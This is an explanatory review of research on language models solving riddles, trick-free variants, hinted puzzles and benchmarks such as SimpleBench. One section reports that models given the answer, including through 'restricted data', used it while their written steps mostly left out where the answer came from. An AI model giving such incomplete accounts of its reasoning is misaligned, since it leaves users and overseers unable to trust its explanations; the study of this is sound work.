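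In the second experiment, 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered three riddles and three trick-free items on paper, with no time limit. The table shows the scores under the more lenient of the two marking schemes. The last column shows how many of the 30 genuine riddles each model could complete almost word for word.

| Solver | Riddles | Trick-free twins | Riddles completed almost word for word |
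|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| All models | 84.9% | 50.7% | |
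| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The models did much better than people on the riddles and much worse on the matching puzzles without a trick. Their average scores across both kinds were almost the same, at 67.9% for the models and 65.8% for people, so a test that mixed the two and reported only one score would not have shown the difference.

Of the models' wrong answers to trick-free items, 90.8% used an inventive approach where a literal one was enough. *h* is therefore about 45% of all their trick-free answers, and *e*, their accuracy on the rest, is about 92%. People took an inventive approach to only 11.6% of the trick-free items. Even if all of those answers were wrong, people's accuracy on the rest was no higher than 91%. Models therefore did about as well as people when they did not impose a trick, and imposing tricks accounts for almost the whole gap in accuracy.

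People most often made the opposite mistake of taking a riddle literally, which accounted for 57.6% of their errors on the genuine riddles. In most of their other errors, they presumably looked for a trick but found the wrong one.

Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people adapt their approach to the problem, while models respond to how it looks. People did switch approaches more. They took an inventive approach to 63.3% of the riddles and 11.6% of the twins, compared with 82.7% and 49.7% for the models. But people may also have scored highly on the twins because those who suspected a trick and couldn't think of one fell back on the literal answer, which is wrong for a riddle and right for its twin. Fascendini and colleagues accept that people lean towards literal readings, probably because these take less effort.

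The models also varied widely around these averages. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the riddles and the worst on the twins. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than people on both. The researchers estimate that it took an inventive approach to about 98% of the riddles but only 3% of the twins. People changed their approach far less between the two sets. Gemini, the best model tested, is therefore an exception to the paper's general claim that people are better than current models at judging what kind of reasoning a problem needs.

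The exact percentages are uncertain because there are only 30 pairs. One model's ten answers to the same riddle tend to agree, so they provide much less information than answers to ten different riddles would. For Opus 4.6, the researchers' statistical model estimates accuracy on the twins at between 20% and 43%. That is still far below its score on the riddles, and the drop was statistically significant for all nine models.

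### Does knowing the riddle hurt on its twin?

If recall causes these errors, a model should do worst on the twins of the riddles it knows best. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues used the completion check described earlier, in which a model receives the first 40% of a riddle and must continue it word for word. They chose 40% because, in a pilot, the first 20% was often too short to identify the riddle, and the first 60% left little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?"

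They scored each continuation with a measure called ROUGE-L. Let *L* be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order, though not necessarily without gaps, in both the continuation and the real text. Let *P* be *L* divided by the number of words the model wrote, and *R* be *L* divided by the number of words in the real text. The score is

F = 2PR/(P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.8 or more as nearly word for word. For example, the real text might continue "stayed one night and rode out on Sunday. How is this possible?" while a model writes "stayed three days and rode out on Sunday. How is that possible?" Both have twelve words, and nine of them match in order, so *P*, *R* and *F* are all 0.75. This model would just miss the threshold, although it has plainly memorised a version of the riddle.

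All nine models completed a riddle whose answer is an echo, and six completed one whose answer is a map. There were also riddles that no model could complete. Models that completed more riddles also tended to solve more of them (rank correlation 0.88).

Comparing individual riddles is more informative. For each increase of one standard deviation in the completion score, the odds of solving the riddle were 1.43 times as high, and the odds of solving its trick-free twin were 0.76 times as high. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this corresponds to a rise from, for example, an 80% chance to about 85% on the riddle, and a fall from 50% to about 43% on the twin. The 95% confidence intervals, 1.10 to 1.84 for the riddle and 0.64 to 0.90 for the twin, both exclude 1, which would mean no relationship.

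The two associations run in opposite directions, which matters more than their sizes. A model that is better at puzzles in general should do better on both versions, so general ability cannot explain why a higher completion score goes with worse results on the twin. The analysis also allows for some models being better overall and some riddles being easier.

The link between memorising a riddle and failing its trick-free twin is still only a correlation. The riddles that models can recite are the famous ones, which may also be the most typical in form, so their twins might prompt a trick answer even from a model that had never seen the originals. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without particular riddles. Memorising a riddle also doesn't always lead to the error. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of the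 riddles, yet one solved 34.6% of the twins and the other 86.0%.

### Items with two defensible answers

Some of the items have more than one valid answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer per item, but they noticed this while marking and added the lenient scheme, which is generous. In one item, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and the scheme accepts the answer that his horse is called Sunday and Monday is the day he left.

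Under strict rather than lenient marking, human scores fall from 50.5% to 36.7% on the riddles but only from 80.5% to 77.4% on their trick-free twins. The researchers estimate that the models' odds of answering correctly were about 11 times as high on a riddle as on its twin under lenient marking, and about 14 times as high under strict marking. Ambiguous items therefore cannot explain the result, unless the twins have many more valid answers that neither marking scheme lists.

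### A question that implies a trick

The wording of some items is a more serious problem. In one, a man arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday, and the question is "How is that possible?" People normally ask that only when something needs explaining, so a solver might invent a trick to explain it.

But only nine of the 30 twins ask how something is possible. Most of the others ask "What am I?" or put a plain question, such as which shape is the largest. Even if the models had failed all nine every time and answered everything else correctly, they would have scored 70%. They scored 50.7%, so at least 19 points of the shortfall come from items without that phrase. (Being asked "What am I?" may suggest a riddle too, and Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which features set off the search for a trick.)

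Researchers at Mount Sinai found a similar error in a case that is not a riddle. In a standard medical ethics problem, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. When the researchers changed the case so that the parents had already agreed, many models still recommended overriding the refusal. An ethics case gives no reason to expect wordplay, so this error looks more like recall of the familiar case. The hospital's account doesn't give figures for how often it happened.

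### Guessing what the asker wants

A broader objection is that expecting a trick is reasonable. Almost every riddle-shaped question on the web has one, so a model that answers as if there is one will usually be right. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models are not checking whether the content calls for a trick, whether one calls this pattern matching or rational inference.

Their reply works against a solver who decides before reading the details, but less well against one who reads them, sees the plain answer and doubts that anyone would ask something so easy. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 riddle-shaped questions have a trick, and that people misquote one in a hundred of those in a way that removes the contradiction. A solver will then meet 99 misquoted riddles and 100 plain questions, so when it sees a cowboy who leaves on Monday, it should think a misquoted riddle about as likely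 as a plain question. With these made-up rates, answering that Friday is a horse would be a fair guess at what the asker meant, though a better response would mention both possibilities. The prompt discouraged mentioning both by demanding one definitive answer.

People also read more into a question than it literally says. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) re-examines an earlier claim that models understand simple statements less well than people do. It reports that people and weaker models both had particular trouble with questions that invite an inference which may be appropriate, and attributes this to a shared sensitivity to what a speaker probably means. This sensitivity may also cause some wrong answers to trick-free riddles, which would make those answers poor evidence of an inability to reason. The original riddle scores would still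 not be good evidence of reasoning, because a model that answers "the horse is called Friday" whether or not the days conflict has not shown that it noticed the conflict.

### Trick-free puzzles with thinking mode on

Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used thinking mode, and the one-sentence explanation left little room to reason in the answer itself. More reasoning might have corrected many of the errors. However, their report is doubtful for the two Gemini Pro models. They say they kept the default settings apart from switching thinking off for Qwen3.5, but Google's documentation page *Gemini thinking* says thinking is on by default for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* adds that 3.1 Pro uses the highest thinking level unless the user picks another, and does not support "minimal", the setting closest to off.

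Thinking may therefore partly explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusually good score on the twins. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0%, so if both models were thinking, it did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro much.

Earlier tests of thinking mode on trivial puzzles give mixed results. In Malek and colleagues' main comparison, models built to reason at length, such as o3 and o1, did far better than GPT-4o. Yet on the 64 puzzles with simple answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53% and its thinking version only 36%. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, made the comparison more directly. They wrote 80 trivial versions of ten classic puzzles, and where an edit left several plausible answers, they added an instruction such as to find the simplest valid solution. Four of their models could run with thinking on or off:

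| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% |

Thinking lowered three of the scores substantially and left the fourth unchanged. All the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so models with thinking "off" still reasoned briefly. The result therefore does not show how models would do if they had to answer at once, as in the riddle experiment. The 80 items also come from only ten puzzles, so a few awkward originals could have a large effect.

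Jang and colleagues then used a language model to judge whether the opening paragraphs of each response reflected the changed condition. For Qwen3-32B, the share that did rose from 84% with thinking off to 96% with it on. Accuracy among those responses fell from 74% to 38%, as the model more often reasoned its way back to the old answer.

One of their puzzles is based on the famous problem of how fast a pair of rabbits multiplies, but the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A thinking model dismissed this reading as trivial, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and produced the usual growing sequence. A model that does this does evaluate the puzzle's content, unlike the models Fascendini and colleagues describe, but it rejects the literal reading, as a solver would who suspected that the riddle had been misquoted.

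If that suspicion caused all the wrong answers, telling the model that the question contains no mistakes should prevent them. Jang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B on 34 altered competition maths problems, but not on the puzzles. Three versions of the note raised its score from 30% to between 36% and 43%, gains too small to distinguish from noise with so few problems. Without a note, it scored 73% on the original problems.

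All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest test on somewhat newer models comes from medicine. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions in which a familiar cue points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient on blood thinners is less alert than usual, which would normally call for a brain scan to look for bleeding. But this patient has anencephaly, which the researchers treat as having no brain, so there can be no brain bleed and the right choice is to gather more information.

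Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75% at its highest reasoning effort setting, and five physicians averaged 66%. Neither Claude nor Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 Fast differed significantly from the physicians, but models without extended reasoning did poorly. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 11 of the 20 questions that most of the physicians failed. This comparison is unfair to the physicians, since the researchers picked those questions because physicians had missed them.

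These results suggest that longer reasoning can help a model avoid a familiar but wrong answer. They are weaker evidence about trick-free riddles, because the test questions require medical knowledge and have no original versions for comparison. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more data. If that option is usually correct, a model could score well by choosing it whenever it appears, without identifying what makes the familiar answer wrong.

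## What hints and introductions do to the score

A tester can change the text around a puzzle as well as the thinking mode. A *hint* adds information about the answer or how to reach it. An *introduction* adds text about the kind of task, such as a warning that the question may be a trick. In the riddle about the cowboy who arrives and leaves on Friday, "Friday need not be a day" is a hint. "This riddle depends on wordplay" is an introduction, because it would fit many other riddles too.

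A hint can help a model in several ways. If a model fails a puzzle and then solves it with a hint, the gain alone does not show that the model could already reason and lacked only one fact.

### Four ways a hint can help

A German riddle in Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CulturalRiddles*, asks for the name of "the German 9/11". Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, on which several turning points in German history fell. The answer is *Schicksalstag*, "day of fate". Suppose a model fails this riddle and the tester adds one of these hints:

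| Hint | What it does | What is left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| "Read the day before the month." | Supplies a missing step | Recall what 9 November means to Germans and what they call it |
| "The answer has 13 letters." | Narrows the options | Drop *Mauerfall* (the fall of the Berlin Wall), which has nine |
| "1918, 1923, 1938, 1989" | May trigger recall | Complete a list that often appears beside the word |
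| "It means 'day of fate'." | Hands over the answer | Translate three words |

All four could turn a wrong answer into a right one. Only the first leaves the model most of the riddle's reasoning to do, and even there the hint gives away the step that distinguishes a riddle from an ordinary question.

Narrowing the options can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. To see whether added structure would restore correct reasoning, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their more open-ended altered puzzles to limit the possible answers, for instance by offering three plausible candidates. But a model that can solve 30% of the open puzzles and guesses among three candidates on the rest would score about 53%, a gain of 23 points from guessing alone.

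Testers can separate these effects with several controls. An *irrelevant hint* has the length and style of a real one but no useful content. If it raises the score as much as the real hint does, the gain comes from something other than the real hint's content, such as the suggestion that the first idea is wrong. An irrelevant hint can also lower the score, because a solver may reasonably assume that a hint matters. A *wrong hint* tests how readily a model accepts what the tester tells it. Giving hints one at a time shows how much information the model needs and whether it abandons an earlier idea when a new hint contradicts it. To check for triggered recall, a tester can compare the gain on old puzzles with the gain on puzzles written after the training cutoff.

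### Forum puzzles with their hints removed

People who post puzzles on Puzzling Stack Exchange often add hints. Sharma and colleagues included these hints for the main *PUZZLING-BENCH* scores, then ran an ablation, repeating the test on the two best models without the hints. Forty of the 255 puzzles had hints, and GPT-6.1 Sol gave usable results in both runs for 38 of them.

| Model and puzzles | Number | Solved with hints | Solved without | Change |
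|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, all hinted puzzles | 38 | 21 | 17 | −4 |
| with one hint | 21 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| with two or more | 17 | 11 | 7 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, all hinted puzzles | 40 | 20 | 14 | −6 |
| with one hint | 21 | 11 | 10 | −1 |
| with two or more | 19 | 9 | 4 | −5 |

Removing the hints lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 10.5 percentage points, which is only four puzzles, and Opus 5.5's by 15 points, which is only six.

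The puzzles without hints show how much of this could be noise, because their prompts were identical in both runs. GPT-6.1 Sol solved only three more of these puzzles in the second run, and Opus 5.5 solved one fewer. But for each model, between 9 and 13 puzzles changed from solved to unsolved, and between 9 and 13 changed the other way, so about a tenth of the results differed between runs.

If the hinted puzzles are just as unstable, about four of them would flip even if the hints did nothing. If four results flip at random, each equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the net change is √4, or 2. GPT-6.1 Sol's loss of four is two standard deviations, and Opus 5.5's loss of six is three.

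Results on the hinted puzzles probably vary more by chance than results on the others, because the models solve about half of them and can easily get a borderline puzzle right on one attempt and wrong on the next. If six of GPT-6.1 Sol's results would flip by chance, the standard deviation of the net change is about 2.4, so a loss of four is unremarkable. The evidence that hints helped is fairly good for Opus 5.5 and weak for GPT-6.1 Sol. The two results also support each other less than they seem to, since both models answered the same puzzles with the same hints.

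Almost all of the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints. This is expected if the hints work, since more hints give more information, but the groups contain only 17 and 19 puzzles.

With the hints in place, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 55% of the hinted puzzles and 78% of the others. The hinted puzzles were probably harder to begin with, presumably because people add hints when nobody has found the answer. The gap is therefore not good evidence that hints do harm, and measuring their effect requires running the same puzzles with and without them.

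Hints also contribute little to the headline scores. They account for four of about 250 puzzles, or 1.6 points, in GPT-6.1 Sol's 74.8%, and six puzzles, or 2.4 points, in Opus 5.5's 66.1%. The ablation does not show which of the four effects produced the gain, because Sharma and colleagues did not try wrong or irrelevant hints. Their full collection has 4,825 puzzles with hints, enough for a far larger ablation, but only 37 date from May 2026 or later, so a comparison of old and new puzzles would still be rough.

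### Hints for hard brainteasers

Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, tested hints on more puzzles. They took the 250 mathematics puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users of the website Braingle rated hardest, and removed a few ambiguous ones. Some puzzles already had a hint on the site, and students from a mathematics club wrote hints for the rest. Seven models tried the puzzles with and without hints, and OpenAI's o3 marked their solutions against human ones. The table shows the five strongest models.

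| Model | Maths, no hint | Maths, hint | Logic, no hint | Logic, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79.6% | 82.8% | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 69.2% | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.0% | 56.0% | 37.8% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 70B | 42.4% | 45.6% | 24.4% | 26.0% |

Hints added an average of 2.0 points in mathematics and 3.5 in logic across the seven models. The standard error of a single score is about 3 points, so no single gain is convincing by itself. But scores rose in 12 of the 14 comparisons, which makes a small real effect likely.

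Han and colleagues conclude that the models lack some of the insights these puzzles need and benefit when a hint provides them. However, hints did not help most on the hardest puzzles, where insights are hardest to find and a hint should therefore help most. With hints, the average score fell by 0.6 points on the 50 hardest mathematics puzzles and rose by 2.6 on the 50 hardest logic puzzles. These averages are imprecise because they cover so few puzzles. Many of the hints may also have been too vague to get a model past the hard step, since hints on a puzzle site are meant to help without spoiling the fun.

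A hint can change how a model solves a puzzle without changing whether it succeeds. Han and colleagues had o3 judge whether each solution used *brute force*, meaning that it tried possibilities one after another until something fitted. Models did this less often when they had a hint, on both kinds of puzzle. A tester who looked only at accuracy would miss that change. (The judge was also one of the models under test, so its classifications deserve some caution.)

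Models can also use helpful information badly. In one Braingle puzzle, the solver must find a six-digit number from several clues. The longest clue describes five rearrangements of the number, each made by moving the digits round in a circle. The solver adds all five to the original, and the first and last digits of the total must match the number's last two digits.

There is a shortcut. Over the six numbers, every digit stands once in every position, so the total is always 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416723, the digits add up to 23, and

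111,111 × 23 = 2,555,553

The total begins with 2 and ends with 3, as the clue requires. The long clue therefore only constrains the sum of the digits, and two other clues also concern sums of digits. The human solution starts from this clue and quickly narrows the candidates. o3 left it until last, then wrote out all six numbers for 416723 and added them up.

Han and colleagues suggest that o3 leaves the longest clues until last because they look hardest. One puzzle is weak evidence of a general habit, but it shows why a hint that raises the score only slightly may still contain useful information.

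### When the hint is the answer

The most extreme hint states the answer. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave such hints, some correct and some wrong, to two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models had to solve 100 problems from each of three mathematics tests and one logic test, and write out their steps.

The hint took different forms. In one, a respected professor gives the answer. In another, the answer appears in a line of "restricted data", with a note asking a research assistant to delete the line before prompting the model. Some hints stated the number, while others gave an expression for it, such as 200 + 8/2 for 204. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then judged whether the written steps mentioned the hint. These are the results for AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students:

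| Hint | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: mentions hint | Gemini: accuracy | Gemini: mentions hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | | 68.5% | |
| Correct, from professor | 47.9% | 4.2% | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Correct, from professor, as expression | 25.5% | 14.3% | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| Correct, "restricted data" | 70.8% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| Wrong, from professor | 18.9% | 2.2% | 62.9% | 25.7% |
| Wrong, "restricted data" | 10.0% | 1.1% | 61.1% | 27.8% |

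The size of a gain is a poor guide to how much information a hint contains. Giving the answer as a plain number raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 30 points, while giving it as an equivalent expression raised accuracy by 8, though both hints reveal the whole answer. GPT-4o still got more than half of the problems wrong when the correct answer came from the professor.

The wrong hints help to show what the models did with the correct ones. Let A₀ be a model's accuracy without a hint, A₊ its accuracy with a correct hint and A₋ its accuracy with a wrong one. The share of failures that a correct hint repairs, and the share of successes that a wrong hint spoils, are

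repaired = (A₊ − A₀)/(1 − A₀)

spoiled = (A₀ − A₋)/A₀

If a model copied hints blindly, the share of its wrong answers that became right would be about equal to the share of its right answers that became wrong. With the professor's hints, GPT-4o corrected 37% of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones overall, which looks like a model that accepts an answer only if it seems plausible. With the "restricted data", it corrected 65% and spoiled 43%, which looks much more like copying.

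That reading depends on how plausible the wrong answers were. Marioriyad and colleagues made them by multiplying the correct answer by a random number between 0.1 and 10 and adding a whole number between −100 and 100. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so many of the wrong hints may have been obviously impossible. Wrong hints lowered accuracy more on a set of harder school problems, whose answers have no such limit. Gemini's average accuracy fell from 68% to 45% and GPT-4o's from 68% to 58%.

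Gemini's figures also need correcting because the accuracies cover only replies in the required format, which Gemini often broke. Without a hint it gave 73 valid replies, of which 50 were correct. With the professor's wrong answer it gave 35 valid replies, of which 22 were correct. The table shows a loss of less than 6 points, but the number of valid, correct answers fell by more than half. The correct "restricted data" hint appears to add 24 points, but Gemini gave 49 valid, correct answers with it, one fewer than without a hint. Some of the invalid replies may have contained the right answer, so neither way of counting is clearly fair.

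In the logic test, the one closest to a puzzle, the model must pick out the statements that together imply a given conclusion. Correct hints raised Gemini's average accuracy from 41% to 82% and GPT-4o's from 34% to 62%. Wrong hints lowered Gemini's accuracy by about 7 points and GPT-4o's hardly at all.

GPT-4o rarely mentioned the hints it had used. On AIME, the professor's correct answer raised its correct answers from 17 to 46, but only four replies mentioned the hint. So at least about 25 of the extra correct answers came with written steps that left out where the answer had come from. When the hint was an expression, Gemini mentioned it in most of its replies, perhaps because it had to work out the expression's value.

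Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that training discourages models from disclosing that they used confidential information. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that the prompt asked only for the steps of a solution. A student given the same instructions might not write "my professor told me" either. Either way, testers can't reliably tell from a model's explanation whether a hint gave away the answer.

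### Clues that arrive one at a time

In the board game Concept, one player, the clue-giver, thinks of something and marks clues from a set of 118 to help the others guess it. For the Eiffel Tower, the clue-giver might mark "building" and "metal", then add a second group with "flag", "blue", "white" and "red". If the others guess wrong, the clue-giver can add or remove clues.

In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) had seven models guess the answers to 1,103 English rounds that people had already played online. In one condition, the models saw the final clues all at once and had ten guesses. In the other, they saw the clues in the same order as the original players, along with those players' wrong guesses.

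Every model did worse when the clues arrived in sequence. The average success rate fell from 31.2% to 24.9%, and individual models dropped by 4 to 9 points. With more than a thousand rounds, chance probably doesn't explain the larger drops or the fact that every model got worse. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that models fail to revise their first interpretation when they get new information. Some common errors fit this well, such as repeating a guess that the prompt had already listed as wrong, or naming something that wasn't a building when the main clue was "building".

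But the two conditions also differed in the number of guesses. In the sequential one, a model could guess only as often as the people had at each stage, and in most rounds people needed fewer than ten guesses. The paper's pseudocode is stricter because it counts only the people's wrong guesses, so taken literally, it allows a model no guesses in a round that somebody solved immediately. A model with fewer guesses will find fewer answers even if it revises its ideas perfectly.

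The new clues were also written in response to another player's guesses. If that player guessed "skyscraper", the clue-giver might add a clue to steer them away from it. A model that had guessed "bridge" would then receive a correction for a mistake it hadn't made. To isolate the effect of the order, a tester could show all the clues at once but allow the same number of guesses as in the sequential condition. The tester could then have a live clue-giver respond to the model's own guesses, to see whether tailored hints help it recover.

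The low overall scores also have other causes. Six of the models had to answer within ten tokens, or a few words, so they had no room to reason. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, could reason for up to 1,000 tokens but sometimes ran out before answering. The people found the answer in 92% of rounds with unlimited guesses and in 63% within ten guesses. The 63% is the fairer comparison with the models' 31.2%.

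### Introductions that are already in the prompt

Many published scores already include the effect of an introduction. Sharma and colleagues begin their prompt by telling the model it is solving a puzzle from Puzzling Stack Exchange. A model trained on that forum could infer from this, for example, that the obvious answer is probably wrong. The prompt for the board game opens by naming the game. Neither study removed the introduction to measure its effect.

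Han and colleagues tested the effect of an introduction they call a "math prompt", which contains instructions to reason rigorously and avoid guesswork, shortcuts and brute force, but nothing about the particular puzzle. Without hints, it raised the average score by 0.1 points in mathematics and 1.5 in logic, less than the 2.0 and 3.5 points that hints added. It also made brute-force solutions less common. For these puzzles, information about the puzzle helped somewhat more than instructions about how to work, though both effects were small.

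An introduction can also target the mistakes models make on a particular test. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues sorted the errors in models' written reasoning on altered puzzles into categories, including unsupported assumptions, distorted clues and earlier mistakes carried forward. They used these categories to design structured prompts, which they say reliably improve results but still leave a gap between the original and altered puzzles.

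That supports the idea that some errors come from careless reading, which better instructions can reduce. However, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the prompts on the same benchmark the errors came from. Instructions that fit 25 known puzzles and their variants may help less with unfamiliar ones.

### SimpleBench and its specially written prompt

SimpleBench is a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, with questions about space and time, social situations and linguistic tricks. The questions are meant to be easy for people but not for models. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the test has 213 questions with six options each, and a model's score is its average over five attempts at each question.

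The standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning who always picks "the most realistic answer". This is already a mild introduction, because it suggests picturing the situation rather than doing the calculation that a question seems to require.

The tempting options misled older models. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, below the 16.7% expected from blind guessing, so it probably wasn't choosing its wrong answers at random.

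The makers also wrote a prompt to get the best results on this test and tried it on selected models. An earlier version of the SimpleBench page reports only slight improvements and concludes that "fundamental limitations remain". The best model it discussed was OpenAI's o1-preview, with 41.7%. *A NotSo Simple Way to Beat Simple Bench* (Sane and McLean, 2024) reports better results for o1-preview and other models of that year, using a procedure with several rounds of reasoning and consistency checks. This procedure gives a model more computation as well as more instructions, so the gain does not show that wording alone helps.

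Later models raised the score far more than any prompt had raised it for the early ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable then reached 81.9%. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the web browser company Tabbit, lists Claude Fable 5.1 (86.6%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro (86.5%) as the leaders as of 8 September 2026. The failure of a special prompt with the models of 2024 therefore did not reveal a lasting limit on what language models can do.

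The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people, who according to Tabbit answered 25 random questions each. The standard error on those 225 answers is at least 2.5 points, and more if some of the nine were much better than others. Claude Fable 5.1's lead of 2.9 points is therefore too small to show that it does better than people in general, but it does show that these questions no longer separate the best models from people. By November 2026, SimpleBench had crossed out the statement on its page that people outperform every tested model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in its title.

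### What a warning can cost

On a test made up of trick questions, an explicit warning such as "this may be a trick question" would probably help more than a general instruction to reason well. But such a test cannot show how the warning hurts performance on questions without a trick.

The experiment with 30 riddles and their trick-free twins gives some idea of how large the cost of a warning could be. Fascendini and colleagues found that models looked for a trick in 82.7% of the riddles and 49.7% of the twins. Suppose that every puzzle gives a model some impression of trickiness, and that the model looks for a trick whenever this impression passes a threshold. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for riddles and one for twins, the distance between the centres of the curves is

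d′ = z(share of riddles) − z(share of twins)

Each share is the proportion of puzzles in which the solver looked for a trick, and *z* converts it into a position on the standard bell curve. For the models, d′ is 0.94 − (−0.01) = 0.95. For people, who looked for a trick in 63.3% of the riddles and 11.6% of the twins, it is 0.34 − (−1.20) = 1.54, so people were better than the models at telling riddles from twins.

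Now suppose that an introduction only moves the models' threshold and leaves d′ at 0.95:

| Introduction | Looks for a trick in riddles | Looks for a trick in trick-free twins |
|---|---|---|
| None (measured) | 83% | 50% |
| Warns of tricks (calculated) | 95% | 76% |
| Asks for plain, literal answers (calculated) | 40% | 12% |

In this example, the warning raises the score on the riddles by at most 12 points and lowers the score on the twins by about 26. An instruction to answer literally reduces the models' false alarm rate to the human rate, but they then take most of the riddles literally too. These figures are illustrative because the shares are averages over nine very different models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, already separates riddles from twins so well that a warning could add almost nothing to its score.

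An introduction could also raise d′ itself, not just move the threshold. For example, "Check whether the days in the story conflict before you look for a trick" might help a model work out that three days after a Friday is a Monday, though this instruction is close to being a hint. To tell the two effects apart, a tester has to give the same introduction with riddles and with their trick-free twins. If accuracy rises on one set and falls on the other, the introduction has mainly moved the threshold. If accuracy rises on both, the introduction has probably made the model check the details of each puzzle more carefully.

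## Results across languages and cultures

Nearly all the experiments with hints used English puzzles. A riddle from another language and culture tests several things at once, so a wrong answer has more possible causes. Nguyen and colleagues' riddle "Name of the German 9/11" shows four of these causes.

A solver has to understand the language of the riddle. Leading models read German easily, but perhaps not Lumasaba, a language of Uganda. A solver also needs local facts, here that Germans write the day before the month and call 9 November *Schicksalstag*, or "day of fate". Riddles also have conventions. Someone who reads this one literally will look for an attack on Germany instead of reading "9/11" as 9 November. Such conventions vary between cultures. In the same collection, some Tamil riddles draw on old poems about landscapes, and some Persian ones use rhyme and wordplay. Finally, a solver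 has to combine the clues. A model may know both facts about Germany without connecting them.

Here are five of the answers that models gave. The last column suggests possible causes, which an answer alone cannot confirm.

| Answer | Marked as | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Schicksalstag der Deutschen* ("the Germans' day of fate") | Correct | |
| 9 November | Wrong | The model did not know the name, or overlooked that the riddle asks for one |
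| 11 September 2001 | Wrong | The model read the date in the American order, or took the riddle for a plain question |
| The Reichstag fire of 1933 | Wrong | The model looked for a similar shock in German history |
| "I don't know" | Admits not knowing | Any of the four |

The native speaker who graded the answer "the Reichstag fire" noted that it was unrelated. But people do call a comparable shock a country's "9/11", and the Nazis used the fire to seize emergency powers. The error may therefore have come from mistaking the type of riddle rather than from a lack of information about German history.

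A model is unlikely to produce the word *Schicksalstag* if it was not in the training data, so a low score on riddles with such answers is weak evidence of poor reasoning. A high score on traditional riddles may reflect recall rather than reasoning, even if the model learned the riddles in another language. One Hindi riddle in *The Riddle of Reflection* (P M, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a place with roads but no cars, forests but no trees, and cities but no houses. The answer is a map. Most of the models that Fascendini and colleagues tested could recite an English riddle with that answer, so a model might solve the Hindi riddle by recalling the English one.

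### Riddles written for the test

Nguyen and colleagues avoided traditional riddles by asking people to write new ones, as the MERA team did for its closed set in Russian. Over six months, 167 volunteers wrote the 6,191 riddles in *CulturalRiddles*. The volunteers came from 62 communities, each defined by a language and a country, such as Spanish in Cuba, and together covering 51 languages and 45 countries. Each community had a target of 100 riddles, with ten on each of eight shared topics, such as politics, sport and everyday life, and ten on each of two topics it chose itself. The Japanese community, for example, chose public bath etiquette. At least one other native speaker then checked that each riddle was solvable and had clear clues and a correct answer.

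This makes it unlikely that a model has memorised the riddles themselves, though it may well have memorised the facts behind them. However, in a survey of 76 writers, 46.1% said they had tried riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty, and 39.5% said they had used AI to brainstorm. If writers dropped or rewrote the riddles that an AI tool solved, models will score lower than they would on riddles written without that check.

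The second native speaker checked each riddle but did not have to solve it without help. Nguyen and colleagues accept that some riddles depend on knowledge specific to one generation, region or interest, and they report no human score.

### Scores and the amount of web text

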